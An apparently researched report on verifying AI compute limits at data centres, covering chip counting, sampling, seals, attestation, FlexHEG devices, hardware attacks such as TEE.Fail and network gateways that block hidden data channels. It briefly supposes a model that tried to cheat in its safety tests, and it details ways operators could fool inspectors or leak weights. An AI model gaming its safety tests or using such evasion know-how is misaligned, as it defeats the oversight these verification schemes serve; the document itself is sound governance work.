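The inspectors never look inside the Army's enclosures, but they can estimate the most computing power that might be there. At two kilowatts each, the 1,440 accelerators in 20 ordinary racks need about 3 megawatts. If the power feed cannot carry much more, the Army cannot run many extra chips of the same kind. At 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, the 1,440 accelerators would need more than two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁶ operations from the earlier example. This estimate fails if the Army has more efficient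 chips or if its racks are connected to a larger cluster elsewhere.

If the inspectors found no problems, they could report that the commercial racks probably match the inventory and that they found no cable joining the two groups of racks. They could not report what either group had computed, which models were on the machines or whether those models were safe. They also could not rule out that the operator had removed a cable before the visit or that there was another hall elsewhere.

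The plan would need frequent revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the chemical weapons procedures of 1997 still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A list of approved instruments could be out of date before a slow-moving commission agreed on it.

### Identical chips can do permitted or forbidden work

New START limited each country's total number of deployed warheads. A warhead's design didn't affect the count, so inspectors could leave warheads covered and only compare the number on a missile with the number declared for it. An agreement that limited the number of chips would work in much the same way, so the plan above would suit it well.

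Inspectors cannot verify a limit on training from the racks, serial numbers and cables alone. These would look the same whether the developer's 7,200 accelerators spent about 160 days on a training run of 10²⁶ operations or on answering customers' questions. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that inspectors will probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect forbidden training during site visits.

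Andersson Sundén and colleagues make a similar point by contrasting a computing cluster, which can train either medical models or cyberweapons, with the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use. The contrast is weaker with nuclear equipment, because inspectors already deal with machines that have both civilian and military uses. The centrifuges at Resende can make reactor fuel or, with changes to the plant, material for a bomb. Inspectors can tell which the plant is making by measuring how enriched the uranium is.

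Computing leaves no comparable product to measure. Inspectors cannot tell from the size or appearance of a weights file how much computation produced it, and the operator can copy or delete the file in moments. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, a physical test that experts on both sides can check independently.

An information barrier could partly fill this gap. A program would read the secret logs and report to the inspectors only whether any job had exceeded the limit. The August 2026 test of Google's Gemini model used a similar idea, but it relied on Google's own services to confirm that the equipment could be trusted. The British and Norwegian designers instead gave both sides a way to examine their device.

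An AI barrier would also be harder to examine. Inspectors can take apart a simple gamma-ray detector, but they cannot check every circuit in a modern processor. Even a perfect barrier would give the wrong result if the operator left a forbidden job out of the logs.

States that want to rely mainly on visits should prefer limits that inspectors can check by looking at the equipment, such as a maximum number of chips or the slow links between small groups of chips that Scher and Thiergart propose. These limits are cruder than a rule about training and would block some harmless work, but the host could keep its code, customers and military work covered.

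## Checking the building and counting the chips

Inspectors can count a site's chips more easily if they start inspecting while the building is still going up. They can see where the power lines and data cables run, and the host has no secrets inside to cover yet. Baker and colleagues suggest checking designs during construction to rule out hidden rooms. Similarly, nuclear inspectors already verify a facility's layout as well as the material in it, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

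### Comparing the plans with the building

The operator would hand over its floor plans and its electrical and cooling drawings. Inspectors would visit while the underground ducts are open, again before the floors and ceilings are closed, and once more before the first racks arrive. The operator would have to explain any room missing from the drawings and any cable duct leading to the building next door. On later visits, inspectors would only have to look for changes.

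Inspectors shouldn't rely on paperwork alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that what companies had announced didn't match what was happening at two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's in Memphis.

Most of the American federal sites are still at a stage where this would work. Fort Bliss is a likely exception, because its first halls may be finished before anyone agrees on a right of entry. Inspectors can still measure the rooms of a finished building, but they would have to take the host's word for what is under the floor.

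### The fence, the gate log and the guards

Next the inspectors walk the boundary and list every gate, loading dock and tunnel through which hardware could pass. Scher and Thiergart would send all deliveries through a few portals that both sides monitor. They think existing fences and cameras would probably be good enough if the two sides shared them, and that this arrangement could be ready in under two years. The Americans stationed outside the Soviet missile factory X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, as *If you can't trust then verify* recounts. Chips are harder to stop, since one person can carry several in a rucksack, but moving hundreds would take many trips or a lorry.

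The fences and entry checks that keep inspectors out of a guarded site also make it hard to move hardware in or out secretly. On a base, a lorry stops at a gate and a guard records it. Inspectors with access to those records could compare them with the inventory and ask about any delivery that doesn't match.

The guards at the Fort Bliss gate work for the Army, so their log is fairly independent evidence about the chips of a private developer leasing the site, although the Army may be reluctant to expose a tenant that supplies it with computing. If the inspectors are checking the Army's own hall, or whether the United States is keeping a treaty, the guards answer to the party under inspection, and their log is no better evidence than the operator's own inventory. International inspectors would therefore need their own cameras at the gates. Scher and Thiergart warn that putting data centres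 on military installations makes inspection harder.

### How many chips the power and cooling allow

At two kilowatts each, 50,000 accelerators need about 100 megawatts. Almost all of that becomes heat, so the cooling plant has to remove about 100 megawatts too. Inspectors can read the rated capacity of the transformers, power lines, chillers and pumps. If all of these could handle 150 megawatts, the site could power and cool another 25,000 accelerators.

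Spare capacity doesn't prove there are extra chips, because operators install backup equipment and leave room to grow. A site on an Army base will also have its own backup supply, and adding that to the grid connection would double the apparent number of chips. Inspectors should look for the tightest limit, which may be the lines into the hall or the cooling.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers power monitoring ready only for coarse detection and notes that no published study measures how often it raises false alarms. An operator could also run more chips on the same total power by running each at lower power. Each chip would then do less work, though usually not proportionally less, so power sets only a rough limit.

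### Reading serial numbers from a random sample

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) sets out an inspection procedure for American export controls, to check whether chips sold abroad are still where they should be. The company sends the inspectors a list of serial numbers, a rack map and the names of the staff who will escort them. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of chips with the list and photograph what they find.

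The inspectors also need a list of chips from someone other than the operator. For exported chips, the Commerce Department holds licence applications and shipping records, although these show what a buyer has received over time, not what is in the building today. A chip sold to a data centre on an American base leaves no export record, so the list would have to come from the chip's designer or the server's manufacturer.

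Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of 50,000 declared accelerators are missing or replaced, each random pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is in order. The chance that 300 picks are all in order is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one problem. If the share of missing or replaced chips is *p*, a 95% chance requires a sample of roughly 3/*p* chips, as long as the sample is a small part of the whole site.

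| Share missing or replaced | Accelerators | Sample needed for 95% | Time those chips would take to do 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | about 60 | 1.3 years |
| 1% | 500 | about 300 | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 50 | about 2,900 | 63 years |
| 0.01% | 5 | about 22,500 | 630 years |

The last column uses the earlier assumption of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip. On that assumption, a sample of 300 seems enough to protect a training limit of 10²⁶ operations at a site this size, because a theft too small for the sample to catch reliably would be of little use by itself. A cheat could take 500 chips from each of ten such sites and build a cluster that reached the limit in under eight months. But if inspectors sampled 300 chips at each site, the chance that every inspection missed the theft would be less than one in a trillion.

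A much bigger site needs a bigger sample. If Fort Bliss grows to 3 gigawatts and 1.5 million accelerators, 500 missing chips would be only 0.03% of the total, and the inspectors would have to check about 9,000.

The inspectors must also pick chips from across the building. Picking 300 individual chips at random means opening about 240 racks, which could take days and interrupt a lot of work. Checking every chip in four racks of 72 would be quicker and cover nearly as many chips, but if the operator had emptied seven of about 700 racks, the inspectors would have only a 4% chance of choosing one of them. The inspectors should choose the slots at random only after they have closed the hall to other staff, or someone could move good chips into those slots.

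Honest sites will fail this test fairly often if their records are poor. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 accelerators would replace 225 a year. If its inventory were a year out of date, a sample of 300 would turn up at least one mismatch about 74% of the time. Monthly updates would cut this to 11% or less. An agreement should therefore specify what follows a first mismatch, such as a second, larger sample.

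Broken chips are a loophole too, because an operator could report working chips as broken and ship them elsewhere. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that governments buy broken chips cheaply and certify their destruction.

### Inspectors have already counted fake servers

The sampling calculation works only if inspectors can recognise a fake. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a group smuggling servers to China prepared thousands of non-working replicas to show to inspectors. The replicas stood in rented warehouses in Southeast Asia. In August 2025 the manufacturer's own compliance team counted 2,107 servers that prosecutors say were dummies, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia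 Equipment to China*.

That December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, a broker named Ting-Wei Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto dummies. Prosecutors also say that Sun posed as an assistant from the buyer's law firm. He pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty.

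A working data hall is harder to fake than a warehouse full of boxes. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, look for tampered labels and compare the escorts' credentials with the names sent in advance. Inspectors can make a stronger check by cryptographically verifying the identity of a powered-on chip. If they recognised only half the fakes, inspectors sampling 300 chips would detect a 1% shortfall 78% of the time, and they would need to sample about 600 to get back to 95%.

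Surveillance cameras recorded the work with the hair dryer. If the inspectors had been entitled to see the previous week's footage, they might have caught the scheme before opening a box.

### Seals, cameras and return visits

A count is accurate only on the day of the visit. To keep it useful, inspectors need *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where declared items are, which they maintain with seals, cameras and visits.

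A seal shows whether anyone has opened a door or enclosure. One IAEA seal is a loop of fibre-optic cable with a random pattern of light at its ends. Inspectors photograph the pattern and check it against the photograph on the next visit. Sealing every rack would be impractical because replacing 225 accelerators a year means breaking about four seals a week, and staff also have to change cables and power supplies. It would be better to seal spare doors and unused network sockets and monitor the racks with cameras.

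Scher and Thiergart expect that inspectors would want to install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or modifies them. Avellar and Grunewald advise placing each camera in view of another, so that the second records anyone who tampers with the first. They also describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheat would have to fool both kinds of sensor at once. The IAEA's cameras are not sold commercially, and a military host would want to examine any substitute before allowing it into the hall.

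The number of return visits can be seriously disputed. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. The treaty signed that summer left out underground tests. If an operator lends out some of its chips for three months, three randomly timed visits a year have a 58% chance of including at least one while the chips are gone, and seven have an 87% chance. Reliable cameras and seals would let inspectors accept the lower number.

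### Remote sites

Surprise visits are harder at remote sites, but of the three Alaskan installations on offer, Elmendorf-Richardson is next to Anchorage, and Eielson and Clear are within about two hours' drive of Fairbanks. The journey from Washington still takes most of a day, and a winter storm can add another day. If the host must approve the visit before the inspectors set off, the operator has all that time to prepare.

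The problem is worse at bases that only military aircraft serve. Inspectors who need seats on the host's plane reveal when they are coming, and they can't easily challenge a host that blames a delay on the weather.

The travel delay leaves plenty of time to delete logs, but a base with one road and one runway has few routes for moving racks out unseen. Resident inspectors would remove that delay, but someone would have to pay them to live on the base.

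The owner could also send chips to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose picking chips at random by serial number and giving the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to an American embassy or consulate. In Alaska, a federal office in Anchorage or Fairbanks could receive them. This would suit a commercial hall, but a host may not release a chip that has processed classified data.

Inspectors could also direct a staff member carrying a live camera through the hall. Unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code or open a particular rack, make it harder to substitute AI-generated video. Princeton University is developing virtual on-site inspections for sensitive nuclear facilities and plans a demonstration with international participants in 2028.

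Nobody appears to have published an inspection plan for computers under the sea or in orbit. Microsoft kept a sealed container of servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, and nobody could open it until the company raised it. Inspectors would have to count such hardware before it left the dock or the launch site. After that, the hardware would be hard to reach, which would help keep their count accurate, but they couldn't go back to check if they suspected something.

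### Ready on paper, untested in a data centre

Recent surveys rate physical inspection highly. Ansari calls it "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. The paper covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, which are the main obstacles at a military site.

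Avellar and Grunewald rate four ways of checking where chips are:

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | established | high | invasive |
| Fixed cameras viewed remotely | relatively established | medium | relatively invasive, for setup only |
| Live video walkthrough | relatively established | medium | relatively invasive |
| Random chip returns | novel | high | relatively invasive |

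AAL-4 includes short-notice inspections, but its technical difficulties come from its other requirements. Inspectors already know how to walk through a building and read serial numbers, but they lack the authority to do it at short notice.

There appears to be no public record of a trial inspection of an AI data centre under arms-control conditions. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats such trials as a later phase of international cooperation, pointing out that the IAEA's model inspection agreement came thirteen years after the agency's founding. The nearest precedent is a practice nuclear inspection that UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, carried out in Switzerland and described in its *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023). In the scenario, states had promised to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites linked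 to military bases, and the inspectors followed procedures based partly on New START.

Export enforcement may produce the first regular chip counts. Malaysia is considering a law that would let its government monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). One company has announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs (Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*), but this is an internal count, not an outside inspection.

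A developer could run a useful trial without a treaty by secretly replacing a few dozen accelerators in one commercial hall with dummies, then inviting an outside team to inspect it. This would show how often inspectors recognise a fake, a rate that has to be assumed in the sampling calculations above.

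## Using evidence produced by the chips

Accelerators can help inspectors recognise fakes. A dummy server with a real serial-number sticker still cannot produce the digital signature of the chip it imitates. Auditors could also use such signatures to learn what software a machine had loaded without reading its data, which would suit a classified hall. The main problem is that the operator and host have physical possession of the chips for years and could use that time to learn how to forge the evidence.

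### How attestation works

During manufacture, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for a matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the secret key. The circuits that protect the secret key are the chip's *root of trust*. In Nvidia's recent accelerators, these circuits also check that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) is authentic before the operating system can communicate with the chip, as Red Hat (2026) explains.

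An inspector's check would run as follows:

1. The inspector sends the chip a new random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old report.
2. The chip *measures* its firmware by calculating a short fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the firmware at all.
3. It puts the fingerprint, its identity and the random number into a report, and signs the report with a key derived from its built-in secret.
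4. The inspector checks the signature, confirms that the maker has not revoked the certificate, and compares the fingerprint with the maker's reference value.

Nvidia, which sells the dominant AI accelerators, now offers these checks in a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia, the service checks each chip daily or on demand and returns a pass or a fail. However, it supports attestation only on the two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

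An air gap complicates the last step because, even when a customer compares the fingerprints on its own machines, the software relies on Nvidia's cloud for reference values and revocation data (NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*). For air-gapped systems, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which stores copies of this data on site, but customers need an agreement with Nvidia to use it (NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*). Inspectors should ask when the site last updated those copies, because a chip whose certificate Nvidia has revoked since then might still pass.

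A valid signature shows that a genuine chip answered, but the chip could be in another building. The inspector can rule this out by disconnecting the rack from outside networks before sending the random number.

### What commercial chips can and cannot attest

Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists every field in an Nvidia report. The fields cover the chip's model and identity, its firmware and driver versions, whether it started securely and whether its debugging functions are on. An optional field identifies the chip's connections to the switches that join it to neighbouring accelerators, which could help inspectors check how a cluster is wired. No field gives the number of operations the chip has performed, the AI model it trained or the purpose of the work.

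Nvidia's older H100 contains counters for operations and network traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking a hostile operator, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them.

A *trusted execution environment* provides more evidence. It is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter through ordinary software. The central processor signs a measurement of the software loaded into this area, and the accelerator adds its own report. An auditor who had reviewed a training program could confirm that the machine had loaded that exact program. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, states that attestation "proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct". The operator could also run the approved program many times or run something else on other chips. To determine the total work, the auditor would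 need unbroken records from every accelerator.

Until recently, these protections did not extend to work spread over several accelerators. They now do on Blackwell. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links between accelerators and attestation of the whole system. Such a system is still much smaller than a training cluster with tens of thousands of chips.

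Better attestation won't reveal the purpose of a run. A model searching for software flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair or exploit them.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that can sign messages can also help show where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after two milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometres away. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years.

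The method can detect a chip that has left the country, but it is too coarse for most site inspections. A 200-kilometre circle around Fort Bliss includes part of Mexico, and the test could not distinguish the commercial hall from the Army's. An air-gapped chip cannot respond to an outside landmark, so the host would have to accept one inside the fence. Scher and Thiergart say the main security problem is theft of the chip's secret key, because a thief could then use the key to respond from somewhere else.

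An Nvidia official said that the company's monitoring software uses the communication delay to Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location about as well as other internet services do (The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). Nvidia confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America's *Media Monitor*, 2026). Installation is optional, so a smuggler can choose not to install it.

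### The Chip Security Act covers exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check for advanced chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors indicted Super Micro's co-founder (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). The check could be an inspection, a statement by the company or a "ping", in which the chip signals its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

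The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia's software makes his account plausible.

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the Commerce Department would choose among the methods and that the bill specifies only "periodic" inspections, which need not be unannounced. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

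In July, senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026)). On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip measures proposed for that bill (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Congress had not yet passed it.

The committee's text applies to chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not cover accelerators at Fort Bliss or Portsmouth. It could still help inspectors there if chipmakers built the required features into every chip. The Senate version would also order a study of tamper prevention and *workload verification*, meaning checks on what chips compute, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department could later require such features, which would help a safety auditor more than knowing which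 country a chip is in.

### A second processor that watches the accelerator

A *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG, is a proposed device that would produce the records today's chips lack. It would put a *guarantee processor* beside the accelerator, inside an enclosure that detects tampering. The guarantee processor would supervise all instructions and data entering or leaving the accelerator. It could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data and sign statements about the accelerator's work. If anyone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and might permanently disable the chip.

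The owners could set the device only to verify, in which case the accelerator would run any work and the guarantee processor would report on it. They could also set it to enforce rules, so that the accelerator would not run forbidden work or would stop if an outside body declined to renew its licence.

In *Part III*, their report on international uses of FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose installing the devices in data centres for government or even military AI development. They think verifying these sites could matter more to other states than verifying commercial ones. The whole data centre could be air-gapped, and only minimal, verifiable statements of compliance would leave the secret side of the gap, called the "high side".

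The devices would record what the site's chips did. A statement about a training run could describe its size, type of data, safety tests and test results, or confirm only that the run met the agreed rules. If the records covered nearly all the site's work, outsiders could also conclude that no large forbidden run had taken place there. If the site had only a few devices, it could reserve them for tests of the finished model.

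Aarne and Petrie also want military sites to be able to prove that something has gone wrong. If a rival government heard without proof that a model had tried to cheat in its safety tests, it might suspect a trick to make it slow its own work. Signed records could persuade it to take precautions.

In the earlier example of a shared site, the Army used 10,000 accelerators. A yearly statement might read: "No run exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and the devices recorded 99% of available chip-hours." At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the Army could hide about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in the unrecorded 1%, or 3% of the limit. The Army would not reveal its models or data.

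The statement would fit on a single page, which an officer could read before releasing it. The signature is harder to vet because it looks random, so someone could hide a message in it. A typical signature of about 100 bytes is far too short to leak a model but long enough to leak an encryption key. The two sides would therefore need a signature method that gave the device no choice over the signature's digits.

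The arrangement covers only chips fitted with the devices. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government could train a forbidden model in an ordinary data centre or a secret one. It could also stop issuing statements at any time, although other states would notice.

### The inspected party holds the hardware

Current trusted-computing products protect a cloud customer from the cloud company's software, but their designers assume that whoever holds the machine won't physically attack it. *AMD SEV-SNP* states this assumption. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that designers have favoured low running costs even where this meant giving up resistance to physical attack.

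In October 2025 researchers announced TEE.Fail, a physical attack that defeated Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the protections in those companies' server processors. In some cases they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines, and they used such keys to compromise Nvidia's GPU Confidential Computing, The Hacker News (2025) reported. Nvidia's GPUs were vulnerable partly because they rely on the central processor to establish trust, a dependence that Intel describes in its documentation. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not meant to withstand attacks requiring physical access (SecurityWeek). Two other physical attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had become public only weeks before TEE.Fail.

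That answer may satisfy a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company and trusts the company's guards. At a secured compute site, the guards work for the host, which may be the party under inspection. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes to reduce this danger by having an organisation endorse the machines. On an Army base, that organisation would probably be the Army, so its endorsement would help an auditor checking a private tenant but not a foreign inspector checking the United States.

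How much the weakness matters depends on the claim being checked. If every chip has its own key and inspectors match each report to the inventory, a cheat has to compromise every chip whose work it wants to hide. Completing 10²⁶ operations in a year takes about 3,200 accelerators at the rate assumed here. Ansari judges that even a state with specialised laboratories could not economically attack thousands of chips one by one. Stealing a processor key that authenticates several accelerators would reduce the work, and a flaw planted during design or manufacture could affect every chip at once. An attacker who wants to steal a model, by contrast, may need to break only one device.

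Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering, since no device is tamper-proof against a state. Inspectors would open a random sample of devices. If someone had altered 3,200 of a site's 50,000 accelerators, a sample of 46 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one altered device. The inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration, which is harder than spotting a missing chip. Aarne and Petrie suggest the devices also log when they lose power, so the operator has to explain any period in which someone could have worked on them. Cameras and rack seals would make tampering riskier.

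### The host may distrust the inspectors' hardware

The host will have its own fears about a device that monitors everything an accelerator does. The device might record and transmit military work, or contain a hidden command that shuts the chips down in a war. Ordinary products already raise such suspicions. Chinese regulators reportedly asked Nvidia to explain its location software because they feared it could be used for monitoring, and Nvidia denied that the software contained any hidden access (Evertiq (2025)).

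An American base has less reason to suspect an American chip maker, but even a monitoring service run honestly could expose secrets. Nvidia's service, Fleet Intelligence, sends data about the chips' activity and condition to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia publishes the collection program's code, so a host could check what leaves each server. However, a classified site could not send even harmless readings over the internet.

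Militaries would find the licence system in some FlexHEG designs harder to accept, because they could not rely on chips that stop working when a foreign government withholds approval. Military sites should therefore use the verification-only setting, even though it cannot prevent a violation. American legislators have made a similar choice in a bill that explicitly rules out requiring kill switches, backdoors or spyware, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*.

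Aarne and Petrie first propose addressing mutual distrust with an open design that every government can study. The open-source security-chip projects OpenTitan and Caliptra offer a starting point. Publication alone may not be enough, because people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. The designers would also have to justify each choice to experts from the other side. This should work better for software and circuit logic than for the enclosure, because engineers have no comparable method of proving physical defences correct.

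Rival blocs could also each supply a guarantee processor and have the device lock if the two disagreed. A backdoor in one processor would then achieve little. But either bloc could build its processor to disagree on command, which would give it the off-switch the host fears. A military site would be safer if the device reported the disagreement and kept running.

Even if a chip's design is open, the chip in the rack may not match it. Aarne and Petrie propose joint supervision of the factory, with cameras, representatives of each bloc and testing by someone other than the manufacturer. Customers would receive devices at random, so a cheat could not send a bad batch to a chosen buyer. Britain and Norway also chose at random among identical devices, but this scheme would operate on an industrial scale and cost much more.

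Examiners would then test about one finished device in 1,000, taking some apart and imaging them in detail. If *n* devices are bad, the chance of picking at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

| Bad devices | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,200 | 96% |

This protects well against a cheat who needs thousands of altered chips to hide a training run, but hardly at all against a thief who needs only one. The percentages also hold only if examiners recognise an altered chip when they image it. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its design as an unsolved research problem.

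Open design with destructive sampling looks like the best combination, because each side can check the chips without trusting the other's factory. Joint manufacture would add protection but require long negotiations.

### How ready the methods are

Ansari's April 2026 survey rated 20 mechanisms. In its ratings, a "near-term" method needs engineering but no basic research, and one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. Some ratings for chip-based evidence now need correction.

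| Method | Rating in April 2026 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by commercial chips | near-term | available, with daily checks on newer Nvidia chips |
| Attestation that withstands a state holding the chips | requires R&D | unchanged; physical attacks have defeated current products |
| Attestation of the work in protected hardware | requires R&D; limited to one GPU | now covers systems with several GPUs, but not shown for a full training cluster |
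| Location by signal delay, in software | near-term | available as an option; indicates the country |
| Counting operations on the chip | requires R&D | no apparent change |
| FlexHEG statements | requires R&D | no apparent change |
| Built-in off-switches | requires R&D | no apparent change |

The upgrades help an auditor when the site's operator cooperates, but they are much less useful to an inspector who suspects the host, because the methods that would resist a hostile state are still the least developed.

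Ansari cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Even if chip makers started now, the chips would not be widespread until 2032 at the earliest, and the first halls at Fort Bliss are due to open in fiscal 2027. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. An Army lease will outlast many generations of accelerators, so its access clause could require the tenant to install approved verification devices whenever it replaces them.

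## Measuring the computers from outside the chips

An auditor who doubts a chip's own reports can attach instruments to the network and power cables around it. The instruments can measure the traffic carrying results out of a data hall and the electricity entering it, without relying on anything inside the accelerators. The auditor supplies the instruments, chooses their precision and seals them. The operator can still change what the computers do, but it can no longer enter a false reading.

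Measuring from outside the chips suits sites where neither side trusts the other's processors. FlexHEG tries to provide a processor that both sides can trust, but that trust is hard to establish. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

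Outside instruments could also be ready sooner than new on-chip controls. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that engineers could build and install these instruments after as little as several months of focused work, because making a network tap or power meter doesn't require the most advanced factories. Such devices also work with accelerators already in the racks.

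Network taps and power meters still require guards and visits, because inspectors have to know that every data cable passes through the tap and that no second power line bypasses the meter.

### Following a packet through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" for every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. It would give the auditor a fingerprint of all the data that passes through it, and the auditor could later demand an explanation for any of that data. The device exists only as a design, and they estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

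Data travels in small parcels called packets. A packet carrying part of a model's reply to a customer would go through these stages:

1. The packet leaves the server and reaches the gateway, which is the only way out of the cluster.
2. A part called the warden overwrites the fields in the packet's header that the sender could otherwise fill with a hidden message. Where a field has to be random, both sides contribute. Each commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the warden combines them, so neither side can choose the result.
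3. The warden holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message.
4. A processor calculates a *hash* of the packet's contents, the same kind of fingerprint that a chip makes of its firmware. The auditor cannot work back from the hash to the data.
5. The hash goes to the auditor over a separate optical fibre, and both sides record the time. The packet continues to the customer.
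6. The operator stores the full contents for as long as the agreement requires.
7. Weeks later, the auditor picks that hash at random and challenges the operator to explain it. The operator takes the stored contents into a secure facility, where computers hash them again to confirm that they are the original data.
8. The facility re-executes the declared work by giving the declared model the same request. If the reply matches, the declared model could have produced the packet. If it doesn't, the auditor has grounds to investigate.

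The gateway contains processors from both sides, and each side can check the other's. A passive splitter on the fibre to the auditor sends some of the light down a second fibre to the operator, who recalculates the hashes and confirms that the auditor received nothing else. The auditor uses another splitter to confirm that the operator's equipment did not alter the hashes on the way. Both sides can inspect the splitters because they contain no software.

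### How many records the auditor must check

Re-running every reply would need a second data centre, so the auditor checks a random sample, as inspectors do with chips. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* independent checks will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

For a fixed share of false records, the auditor's chance of catching one doesn't depend on how much traffic the site handles, as Cankaya and colleagues point out. But a thief wants a fixed amount of data, which is a smaller share of the traffic at a busier site. Their worst case is a cluster of 200,000 accelerators producing 400 million tokens a second in total. At about 200 bytes per token, that is roughly 7 petabytes a day. To send out a one-terabyte model in a day, the operator would have to falsify about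 0.014% of that day's records, and the auditor would need about 21,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching a false one. Spreading the theft over more days would not improve the operator's odds if the auditor kept making 21,000 checks a day.

This level of checking looks feasible. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects an automated system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. The paper's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of what the hardware it monitors costs, and ideally less than 1%.

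Re-execution may not reproduce the original result exactly, even when the operator is honest, because accelerators round numbers slightly differently depending on the order of their calculations. If the auditor tolerates small differences, the operator can hide information in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In their 200,000-accelerator cluster, that would add up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That total assumes the cluster is fully busy and the operator controls every reply, but they expect any other remaining leak to be far smaller.

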